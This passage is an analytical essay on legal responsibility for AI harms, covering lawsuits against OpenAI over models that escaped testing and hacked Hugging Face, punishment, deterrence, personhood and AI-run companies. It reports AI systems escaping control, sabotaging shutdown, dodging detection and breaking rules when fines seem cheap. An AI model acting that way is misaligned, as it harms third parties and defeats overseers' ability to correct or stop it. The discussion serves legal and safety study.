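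At a press conference, Bonta compared OpenAI with car and toy makers, which may not build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He is right that the models' independence does not excuse the company. To prove OpenAI at fault, though, he still has to show that it tested its models carelessly or misled the public.

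OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint of unfairness has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta had similar accidents, but it is a weak defence. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI should have been prepared for it. A practice can also be common and still be unreasonable. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs had them.

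The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has explained itself. Pusateri told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta accuses it of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A coalition of 15 states also demands an account of the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. By early December 2026, news reports had not mentioned a ruling in either lawsuit. If Bonta's case survives OpenAI's early objections, his lawyers can ask the judge to make the company hand over its internal records. Those records should show whether anyone at OpenAI knew, when the tests resumed on 7 July, that the models had already escaped.

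## What punishment would do to an AI system

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion target OpenAI, not the models that carried it out. Police have occasionally treated a machine more like a suspect. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a Swiss gallery displayed. Swiss police took the program and its purchases into custody, and the authorities later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

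The seizure kept the program from buying more drugs for a while, but it is hard to say what else it did to the program. People can act against a language model in more ways. A user can rebuke it, and its developer can retrain it, restrict what it does or withdraw it.

### A rebuke the model forgets

Suppose the bank that lent money on false accounts rebukes the AI system that wrote them. The system will probably apologise. But a conversation does not normally change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the rebuke is gone once the bank starts a new chat. If another fraudster is using the same model at that moment, their copy never receives the rebuke.

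Some services save notes from earlier chats and show them to the model later, but usually only for the same account. The developer could also add the rebuke to the instructions that the model reads before every conversation. The rebuke would then be just an instruction, which the developer could have given before anyone did anything wrong.

A reprimand also needs a wrongdoer who can care about the wrong. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) quotes the philosopher Goetze, who writes that AI has no sensitivity to moral reasoning, so blaming it is "merely shouting into the void". This overstates how unresponsive models are, since a moral argument can change what a model does for the rest of a conversation. That change doesn't settle whether the model cares, and even if it did care, it would usually have no way to retain the lesson after the conversation ended.

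### Retraining without repentance

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it can affect every later conversation. It is the closest thing to reform, but it is not the repentance that R. A. Duff wants from offenders, because a developer can change a model's dispositions without the model accepting any blame. The retrained version may also have no record of what the earlier one did. If reform only means behaving better afterwards, retraining counts as reform when it works.

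In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

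The advice training is encouraging because it was quite unlike the test. The weaker result matters for anyone who wants to correct a model after an incident. If engineers responded to the Hugging Face intrusion in an obvious way, by running similar hacking tests and giving the model a low score each time it tried to get out, the model might only learn to behave well in hacking tests. Engineers sometimes call such a low score a punishment, since it makes the behaviour less likely.

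Training on reasons may not be reliable either. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He said efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A court that ordered a company to reform its model would therefore need someone to check the result with tests the company had not used in training.

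### Withdrawal and the problem of whom it punishes

Preventing a repeat is easier, because a company that hosts a model can switch it off or cut off its internet access. This is similar to a regulator taking away an accountant's licence, except that the model has no income to lose. Withdrawal is less effective if people have already downloaded the model, because they can keep running it. It also achieves little if the company's next model behaves the same way.

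It is unclear what a court should withdraw. Ungless and her co-authors ask what "the accused" would be when an AI system is distributed or exists in different versions. The hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on only a few models. Shutting down the agents would leave the models intact, and deleting the models would also stop copies that had no part in the attack.

Withdrawing a model hurts the company that sells it and the customers who rely on it. If the company was about to replace it anyway, perhaps nobody loses anything. The model itself is harmed only if it has interests that deletion can set back, and philosophers disagree about what having such interests requires.

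Abbott and Sarch examine two views. Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a living creature because of its characteristic functions, so that drought is bad for a plant. An AI system also has functions, so one could argue that destroying it is bad for it. Joel Feinberg held that interests require desires and aims, which require something like belief. Foot's view seems too broad if it extends to machines, because a lawnmower also has functions and nobody thinks that scrapping one punishes it.

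Abbott and Sarch also consider whether a punishment has to be unpleasant for the one punished. H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and a court still punishes a man who wants to go to prison. Abbott and Sarch mention Anders Breivik, the Norwegian mass murderer, who preferred a prison sentence to a finding of insanity. But Breivik had a life outside prison to lose, whether or not he minded losing it.

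They think AI systems are not conscious, so punishing one would not be unfair to it. They accept that this would change if AI systems could feel pleasure and pain. It would then make more sense to punish them because they deserved it, but it would be much harder to justify deleting one to reassure the public. Sparrow, writing about weapons, similarly concluded that a machine would be fit for punishment only if its suffering mattered.

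### The case for convicting an AI system

Gabriel Hallevy, the best-known defender of punishing AI, argues that if an AI system meets every element of an offence, there is no reason to spare it. Abbott and Sarch are more cautious and limit their case to "hard AI crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person has a guilty mind. This excludes a hacker using AI to empty bank accounts, because the law can punish the hacker.

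They ask whether punishing the AI in a hard case would do any good, whether it would violate the principles that protect the innocent, and whether something else would work better. They accept that current AI systems would probably not respond to the threat of punishment. But destroying an AI system takes away its owner's profits, which gives developers, owners and users a reason to be careful. A conviction would also publicly condemn the harm, which may matter to victims.

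Destroying an AI system would punish its owner, but the cost would depend on the system's value, not on the seriousness of what it did. Losing a cheap shopping program that contributed to someone's death would cost its owner almost nothing, while losing a leading language model over a minor offence could ruin a company. A court that wants to deter the owner can do so more accurately with a fine.

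The requirement of a guilty mind is a harder problem. Abbott and Sarch suggest that the law could attribute the mental states of developers or users to the AI, as it attributes employees' intentions to companies. They recognise that this helps little when no human had the relevant intention. Legislators could instead create strict liability offences that only an AI system can commit. Convicting a person without fault is normally unjust to that person, but Abbott and Sarch see no such injustice to a machine.

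They also separate conviction from punishment. A court might declare an AI system guilty even if nothing could count as punishing it. This would preserve the public condemnation, but it would be odd, because the verdict alone would not affect the model the way it affects a human defendant, who has to live with it. Someone would have to do something to the model, and they would not need a conviction to do so.

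Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject the idea of punishing AI systems. They fear that it would encourage people to see the systems as members of society with a claim to rights, and would require radical changes to criminal law. They propose instead that each AI system have a "Responsible Person", who for a commercial product would normally be the manufacturer or supplier. This person would have a legal duty to supervise the system and could face criminal penalties for neglecting it. If the Responsible Person worked for a company, they would have to be an executive, so that the company could not make a junior employee take the blame.

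This is better than convicting the machine because there is someone to sanction. It would also have helped in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the backup driver. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch saw no urgent need for drastic measures because no hard AI crime had yet attracted much attention. The Hugging Face intrusion may be the first, but it will count as one only if nobody at OpenAI turns out to have been criminally at fault.

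### Treating a sanction as a price

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, think looking for someone to blame is a distraction. They accept that nobody deserves punishment for a hard AI crime, and they do not want to extend criminal law so that someone does. They worry that the law may also fail to prevent such crimes, so they propose a separate system of sanctions for AI agents, aimed only at deterrence.

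Nerantzi and Sartor take their model from the economist Gary Becker, who assumed that criminals compare the expected gains from a crime with the expected penalty. Critics answered that real criminals often calculate badly, and that punishing a person merely to deter others fails to respect that person. Hegel compared such deterrence to raising a stick to a dog. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that neither objection applies to an AI agent designed to maximise a numerical measure of success, because it does calculate and has no moral rights.

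Suppose such an agent trades on a stock market. It can trade honestly and gain 2 units, or it can manipulate prices by placing large orders that it intends to cancel. Manipulation brings in 10 units, but the agent has a 20% chance of being detected and losing 2 units through damage to its reputation. The expected gain from manipulation is (0.2 × 8) + (0.8 × 10) = 9.6, so the agent manipulates. If the law adds a penalty of 100 units on detection, the expected result becomes (0.2 × −92) + (0.8 × 10) = −10.4, and the agent trades honestly.

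They acknowledge that this is not punishment in the strict sense. The agent does not suffer for a past wrong, but only takes the penalty into account before acting. This answers the objection that a machine cannot feel pain. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends its own proposal similarly, arguing that penalties do not require an AI system to feel fear, as long as it behaves as though it has goals.

The result in this example depends heavily on the chance of detection. If that chance falls from 20% to 5%, the agent goes back to manipulating, because its expected gain is 4.9 units even with the penalty of 100. The agent can therefore respond to a sanction by obeying the law or by becoming harder to catch. Human criminals also try to avoid detection, but a trading agent that has no moral objection to crime and can test thousands of strategies might be very good at it.

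A simpler solution would be to forbid the agent to manipulate markets at all, as O'Keefe and colleagues would for serious crimes. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that this is possible but prefer prices, partly because one mechanism could then handle both business and legal decisions. They also point out that breaking a contract and paying compensation is sometimes better for everyone than carrying it out, and an agent that could never break a rule would miss such opportunities. This is a good reason to let an agent weigh up civil damages but not crimes, which Nerantzi and Sartor want to prevent completely.

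The penalty deters the trading agent only because its developer has made it count its user's losses. The Max Planck Institute's *ai crime* project also proposes deterring AI agents in advance. Its sanctions for AI still depend on sanctions for humans, because it would punish only the people who fail to build in a deterrent or who delegate to agents carelessly.

### What agents do when a penalty is possible

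Language models do not have the explicit measure of success that Nerantzi and Sartor assume, so it is an open question whether penalties affect them in the same way. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 models as a purchasing assistant at a fictional company. A state regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200.

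When the instructions only stated the requirement, ten models always chose a certified supplier, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B dropped from 100% to 34% and 48% respectively. The other five models still complied every time, although the researchers write that the fine reduced compliance in all models.

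They compare this with a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a fee. Some of the models may have done something similar, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fine from the effect of learning that audits were unlikely. Even if the fine had been certain, it would have cost the company no more than it saved by using the cheapest supplier, so it would have done little to deter a model that weighed one against the other.

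Another version better tests whether the models calculate. The instructions said that certification was not mandatory, but that an audit was likely and using an uncertified supplier would probably lead to a fine of $7,200. An agent that chose only on cost should have picked a certified supplier. Four models always did, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 18% of trials and GLM 4.7 Flash in 27%. The statement that certification was optional seems to have influenced these two models more than the likely fine. If so, a system of deterrence that assumes careful calculation would work poorly on them.

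In this experiment too, the company would have paid the fine, not the assistant. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) penalised the agents themselves in a simulated town and found that sanctioned agents carried on as before. However, all the agents used one company's models, and a single agent committed most of the crimes. By contrast, in *Law in Silico* (2025), a Qwen model simulated the citizens of various countries, and simulated crime rates fell as the perceived punishment became more severe. The model's answers show that it has learned how people are supposed to react to punishment, but they don't show that it would react the same way when working for a user.

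Models may also avoid enforcement when they can. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could join either a group that punished members who took without contributing or a group that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the punishing group and cooperated, while agents built on reasoning models joined the other group and exploited it. The economic model would predict roughly this behavior from agents that are better at calculating their interests, and the result suggests that voluntary systems of sanctions would attract the agents that need them least.

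In these experiments, a penalty was information that a model could take into account during a task. None of them shows that an AI system learns from past punishment the way a fined accountant might. They also did not test the effect of making the developer pay, which could change how it trains its next model.

### Companies have no body to jail either

People have long raised the same objections to punishing companies. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) trace the debate over whether fines can adequately punish an entity with no body to imprison or soul to condemn. American courts have convicted companies for more than a century, whereas German law has resisted corporate criminal liability. The American experience seems to support Hallevy, who sees no substantive legal difference between convicting a company and convicting an AI system.

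But a sanction can influence a company in ways it cannot influence an AI model. A fine leaves the company's owners with less money and gives people inside the company a reason to avoid another. Its directors can respond by dismissing a manager or changing a policy. A model has no such people inside it. The nearest equivalent is its developer's staff, who are already part of a company that a court can fine.

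Punishing an AI system, like fining a company, can harm innocent people. Deleting a model would hurt customers who had used it honestly, just as a corporate fine falls on shareholders who may have done nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch point out that imprisoning a parent also harms the children, so such harm cannot be a decisive objection to punishing either companies or AI. They mention a proposal to take part of a corporate fine from the bonuses of managers who contributed to the crime. A court could do the same to the managers responsible for a model, though not to the model itself.

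The better argument for corporate punishment is that serious harm can result from many small failures. One engineer overlooks a warning, another is too busy to run a test, and a manager sets an unrealistic deadline. Abbott and Sarch think it would be oppressive to make each of these lapses a crime, and that convicting the company lets the law respond without doing so. They extend this reasoning to AI systems, but it applies more naturally to the company that developed the AI, because the lapses happened there.

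Courts would still have to find a guilty mind in the company. Krook suggests the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", under which courts look for a company's state of mind in its systems, policies and practices. If a company keeps running a process that reliably cheats its customers, a court can infer that it intends to cheat them, even if no single employee planned it. A court might reason similarly about a developer that kept selling a model it knew was helping fraudsters. The idea is less useful when a model does something for the first time.

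Mukherjee and Chang propose examining the AI system itself for evidence about the people behind it. A court would ask what goal the system pursued, what it could predict and what safety measures it had, as substitutes for intention, foresight and reasonable care. In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and it sends out other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Under current law, the agents cannot be sued, and their independence helps to protect the user, the company offering the service and the developer from liability. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the agents' independence and examine the choices those parties made.

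This use of the comparison with companies is sensible, but a system's goal is good evidence of what its developer wanted only if the training worked as intended. OpenAI's models were trying to pass a test when they attacked Hugging Face, which does not show that OpenAI wanted them to break in. OpenAI's safety measures are better evidence, because people at the company chose them.

### Does blaming the machine let people off?

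Many people want to punish AI, even though they doubt that punishment would work. Gabriel Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people in two studies published in 2021, using cases in which AI systems and robots had caused serious harm, for example in medicine and war. As Ungless and colleagues summarise the results, participants held the machines moderately responsible and said they wanted to punish them. But most would not give a machine the assets or independence that Lima's team considered necessary for punishment. They expected punishment only to reform the machine, and doubted that it would give the machine what it deserved or deter it from repeating the mistake.

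People may act on the impulse to punish a machine without being able to defend it. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, a computer program divided money unfairly with participants, who gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would receive less. Afterwards, they recognised that money meant nothing to it. Their behaviour resembles that in the human experiments Danaher used to predict a retribution gap, although an unfair split of a small sum is much less serious than a death.

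Ungless and colleagues warn that the law's response could leave victims unsatisfied, which they call a "satisfaction gap". Christina Mulligan, a law professor, argues that victims cannot choose to feel satisfied when a court punishes a developer instead of the robot that hurt them. She may be right about the psychology, but Abbott and Sarch reply that a demand for punishment can be popular and still unjust. Deleting the system may also satisfy victims less than they expect, especially if the company releases a very similar model the following month.

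Blaming an AI system need not excuse anyone, because the system and its developer could in principle both be fully to blame, like James Perry and the man who hired him. In *Beyond the Responsibility Gap* (2025), Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University, argues that developers, users and AI systems can share duties to correct harm, even if nobody intended it. This could help get mistakes fixed quickly. But if the AI system fails in its share of the duty, only the people can be sanctioned.

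There is good reason to worry that blame will shift from people and companies to AI systems. Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot, and people in the die-roll experiments cheated more when a machine reported the numbers for them. In the research that Ungless and colleagues review, people usually blamed a human more than an AI system for the same action, but this does not show whether blaming the AI made them more lenient towards its developer.

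Researchers could test whether punishing an AI system protects its developer. They could describe the same accident to two groups, tell only one of them that a court had ordered the system deleted, and ask both how large a fine the developer should pay. If the group told about the deletion chose a smaller fine, the deletion would be protecting the developer.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that making an AI system liable in its own right could shield manufacturers and users, and leave victims suing a defendant that owns nothing. Such liability also gives companies less reason to make their systems safe. A company would willingly give up an old model if that ended the case against it. If courts ever order a model deleted, they should make clear that the deletion does not reduce what the company owes.

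## Proposals to give AI systems legal duties or legal personhood

Most legal systems distinguish subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which have neither. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, AI systems are objects everywhere that lawmakers or judges have ruled on the matter. A court that ordered a company to delete a model would therefore not be convicting the model. When an object does harm, courts look for a person connected with it, such as the manufacturer of a faulty product or the owner of an animal. Several proposals would change this, some only slightly and others by letting AI systems run companies.

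### Judging the AI as if it were a person

Under the most modest proposal, AI systems would remain legal objects rather than become legal persons. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, argues that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves. If an offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. OpenAI would be treated as having hacked Hugging Face, and an individual who ran a DeepSeek model on a rented server would be responsible for that model's actions.

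The deployer would pay the fine. The proposal would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting OpenAI, because a prosecutor could use what its agents wrote about hacking as evidence of the company's guilty mind. It would help prosecutors much less in the Florida shooting, where a jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT was more like a firearms instructor who suspected nothing or one who intended murder.

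One commenter on the post objected that a man whose dog bites someone should pay for the stitches, but that treating him as if he had bitten the victim himself would be "frankly deranged". The post's author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter pointed out that American prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee, although they can charge the employee. The proposal could therefore treat a company more harshly for its AI's crime than for the same crime by a junior employee.

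Another risk is that developers might train their models not to express suspicions, which would make misconduct harder to notice. If a model's written reasoning can be used to convict the company that deploys it, the company is safest with a model that never writes down anything incriminating.

### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the proposal for law-following AI, wants the law to impose real duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) accepts that the as-if approach has advantages. It requires no new legal category, and people already reason this way about the King of England, whose actions they can call lawful or unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution.

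His main objection is that AI agents can do things no human can, such as copying themselves, deleting their own memories or dealing with hundreds of people at once. If an agent erased its record of a conversation that later became important in a lawsuit, a jury would struggle to imagine a person doing the same, because people cannot choose to forget. The as-if approach also fails for rules that apply only to AI. No human could break a law requiring AI agents to identify themselves to customers as non-human, so asking whether a human would have broken it is pointless.

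O'Keefe also argues that giving AI systems real legal duties would make vicarious liability possible. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a wrong, and something without duties cannot commit one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that explains how English law applies to new technology, took the position in a January 2026 consultation draft that AI has no legal personality. On this view, AI cannot be liable itself and nobody can be vicariously liable for it, so the victim has to show that a person or company is liable in another way, such as for negligence.

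This last argument is the weakest of the three, because legislators could make companies liable for their agents as they are for their employees. O'Keefe recognises this option but thinks real duties would be simpler. His point about how strange AI agents may become is stronger, but it also creates a problem for his proposal. If a jury cannot tell what a reasonable person would have done in the agent's place, it still has to work out what a reasonable agent would have done, and calling the duty real does not help with that.

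An agent with duties but no property cannot pay anyone, so the person or company it works for would pay. Its duties would mainly give developers a standard for designing agents that refuse illegal orders, and legislators could set that standard directly.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". In the same resolution, Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

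In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected to legal personality for robots, saying the idea overestimated what robots could do. They also argued that a robot's legal status could not be modelled on that of a human being, because the robot would then have human rights, or on that of a company, because a robot would not have people behind it to represent and direct it. The European Parliament later changed its position, and its October 2020 resolution on liability said that giving AI systems legal personality was not necessary.

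An electronic person could lose only the money somebody had set aside for it. Manufacturers or owners would provide this money, probably as insurance premiums, and customers would bear some of the cost through higher prices. But insurance does not require personhood. Insurers already pay the victims of car accidents, although cars are not legal persons.

### Ships and rivers

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that deciding what an AI really is will not settle how the law should treat it. The paper describes personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. A society could, for example, make an AI system subject to sanctions without letting it vote.

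Leibo and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI systems without an owner. An agent could earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They propose borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

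They model the rights in the bundle on those of the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 and which local Māori regard as an ancestor. A community might one day feel similar obligations to an AI that had taught its children and preserved its history for generations.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* disputes this reading of both examples. Suing a ship gives the court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, but it does not make the ship responsible for anything. The US Supreme Court did not hold the casks responsible when it decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828. In the river example, the legal person is really an organisation connected with a group of people.

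The paper distinguishes legal persons that the law creates and can abolish, such as companies, from human beings, who exist regardless of the law. Recognising human beings as persons brings rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. A legislature that wanted only to give victims someone to sue would therefore have to make clear that AI systems were persons only in the sense that companies are. According to the paper, the label "object" will probably become awkward for some future AI systems, for instance if people want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance.

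The paper seems right about ships, and its interpretation makes it easier to deal with an AI agent that has no owner. If courts can seize a ship even though it is not a legal person, legislators could let them seize an agent's money in the same way. Seizing the software would be harder because, unlike a ship, it can be in many countries at once.

### Companies run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose the most developed form of AI personhood, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It would be a company that AI systems run and humans own, and it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that the owners would have to disclose their identities and publicly record any change of ownership.

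Arbel and his co-authors think that holding humans liable will not be enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, they argue, a legal system that could act only against Wal-Mart would be perverse. The employee knows his plan and can choose not to carry it out, while his managers may have no way of finding out about it. Likewise, an AI agent makes many decisions that its user never sees.

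They argue that an A-corp would give the AI systems running it a reason to avoid causing harm. Whatever an AI system's goals are, it needs computing power to pursue them, and computing power costs money. If the A-corp has to pay damages, its AI systems have less to spend on their goals.

The Wal-Mart comparison is weaker than it looks because an AI developer can retrain its model, though not always reliably, while Wal-Mart cannot change an employee's character. Making the developer pay may therefore do more good than making an employer pay.

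It is also unclear whose money the A-corp would lose. Arbel and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that the human owners could take its profits as dividends or close it down. If the owners control the money, a fine mainly punishes them, and the law could fine them directly. The AI has something to lose only if the owners let it spend some of the money on its own goals. Arbel and his co-authors think owners might agree to this, as a kind of salary, if the company was doing well.

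Salib and Goldstein had already argued for such an arrangement in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), but to address a much greater danger than unpaid damages. They imagine powerful AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. People might try to switch such a system off before it can harm them, and it might try to disable them before they can. Each side may then attack first, although both would be better off at peace. A promise to leave each other alone would not help much, because neither side could trust it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting.

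Suppose an AI system earns one unit a week from honest work and could steal 20 units once, after which nobody would deal with it again. It would gain more from honesty if it expected to keep working for a year, but more from theft if it expected its developer to replace it in five weeks. Bargaining therefore depends on the AI having a long future, or at least caring about a company that will outlast it. It also depends on the AI still needing people. A system that could take whatever it wanted would have little reason to respect a contract, and the property it had earned by then might make it more dangerous.

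Arbel and his co-authors respond to a similar worry about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. They say courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and other A-corps would have an interest in stopping the rebel because they profit from an orderly market. This argument is plausible while no single AI system is much stronger than the rest, but it is less reassuring if the other A-corps run on the same model.

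### Argentina's attempt

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run by AI agents or robots and would not require them to have human shareholders. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that President Javier Milei, in an article for the *Financial Times*, compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and argued that such companies could not exist without limited liability.

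Even the first draft relied on people more than Milei suggested. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the most autonomous kind of company would still have needed a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it was set up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody would be clearly accountable for the company's decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that regulators would find a named company easier to deal with than software operating out of sight.

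Milei has a point, since a registered company is easier to find than an anonymous program. But finding it helps little if it has no money and nobody else is responsible. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the government gave way in August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, so that someone could be held responsible. A Senate committee was still debating the bill at the time. However, the responsible person could be either a human being or a legal person, including another company with very little money.

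### Hiding behind a company with no money

Owners have long used poorly funded companies to limit their liability. *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) concerned a pedestrian run over by a taxi in New York. The taxi belonged to a company that owned two cabs and carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. William Carlton allegedly controlled ten such companies. New York's highest court held that carrying so little insurance was not enough to make him personally liable.

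Thin funding also weakens deterrence. Suppose a company can spend $5,000 on a safety measure that removes a 1% chance of causing $1 million in damage. If the company could pay for all the damage, its expected loss without the measure would be $10,000, so the measure would be worth buying. If it has only $100,000 to lose, its expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the measure saves it money. An AI system that calculated as carefully as supporters of A-corps expect would reach the same conclusion.

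The problem affects every proposal that puts liability on whoever runs the AI. One commenter on the forum post predicted that individuals would set up a company solely to run their AI. An electronic person with a small insurance policy would protect victims no better than one of Carlton's taxi companies did.

Antonia Waltermann, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, rejects the argument that AI systems should not be legally responsible because others could hide behind them. She is right that making an AI system responsible need not shield anyone else, since the law can hold an employee liable without releasing the employer. But legislators would have to keep developers liable, and companies would have good reason to lobby against that.

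Arbel and his co-authors would start with limited liability for the owners of A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them, but are willing to consider unlimited liability if experience shows that it is needed. They point out that courts can already make owners pay if a company is inadequately funded, if the owners mix its money with their own or if they use it to conceal fraud, and they think courts should apply these rules aggressively to A-corps. People who carelessly build or instruct a harmful AI would also remain liable.

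Carlton's case suggests that victims should not rely too heavily on the first of these rules. A pedestrian hit by an A-corp's delivery robot, unlike a customer, has no chance to refuse to deal with an A-corp that has no money. A better safeguard would be to require every A-corp, before it starts operating, to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it could plausibly do.

### Which AI is the defendant?

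Giving an AI system duties or property also requires a way to tell it apart from other AI systems. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on a GPT model and sends out a group of cheap Qwen agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to sending the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

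The defendant could be that copy, all 18 Claudes, the Claude model or the whole group. Srinivasan (2026) similarly argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent, but in today's systems a main agent may divide a task among specialised agents from different companies.

Arbel and his co-authors separate two problems. The easier one, "thin" identity, is to find the human who sent an agent. The harder one, "thick" identity, is to work out which AI systems share the same goals, so that a sanction affects the right ones. In their example of the twins Anna and Betty, Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both.

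Nobody knows which of these situations a model's copies resemble. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that they were the only copy and would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and his co-authors take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may only be responding to dramatic wording.

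A-corps would let a court avoid the question. Each would have a secure digital key, and the AI system in charge could give other agents limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. A bank could check the permission without knowing which agent was using it. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permission back to the A-corp and its owners. Arbel and his co-authors rely on competition to deal with the harder problem. An A-corp that gave too much power to an agent with different goals would lose its money and fail, leaving those whose agents worked towards the same ends.

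The keys work well for agents that buy things and sign contracts, since banks and shops could refuse to deal with an agent that had none. They are less useful against an agent that breaks into a computer, because it acts without the owner's permission. Arbel and his co-authors would make registration compulsory and penalise businesses that deal with unregistered agents, but someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer could still avoid registering it. Competition would also be slow to remove badly run A-corps, and some would harm people before they failed.

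Courts can sometimes easily avoid the problem of counting AI agents. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI had trained and run all of them. To hold OpenAI liable, a court does not have to decide whether they were one agent or 700. It would need to count them only to punish the agents themselves.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI and for other things, including plants, bodies of water and the weather.

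House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. It would hold people and companies responsible for any harm the systems caused. In England, the Law Commission raised legal personality for AI as a possible reform in a July 2025 discussion paper but did not recommend it.

These bans would prevent electronic persons, but they may not stop A-corps, because the company, not the AI, would be the legal person. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through software. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human. Such a rule, like Ohio's proposed ban on AI directors, obstructs AI-run companies more directly than a law that only says an AI is not a person. But a human director who approves whatever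 the AI suggests would satisfy the rule without controlling the company.

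## Who pays: strict liability, negligence and legal shields

An AI system has no money, so when it does harm, either a person or company pays for the damage or the victim is not compensated. A careful developer still has to pay under strict liability, but not under negligence. A legal shield protects developers from certain claims, so the victim has to sue somebody else, often a criminal with no money. The European Union has adopted strict liability for some harm caused by software. American courts mostly rely on negligence, and the White House has asked Congress for a shield.

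### Europe's rules for defective software

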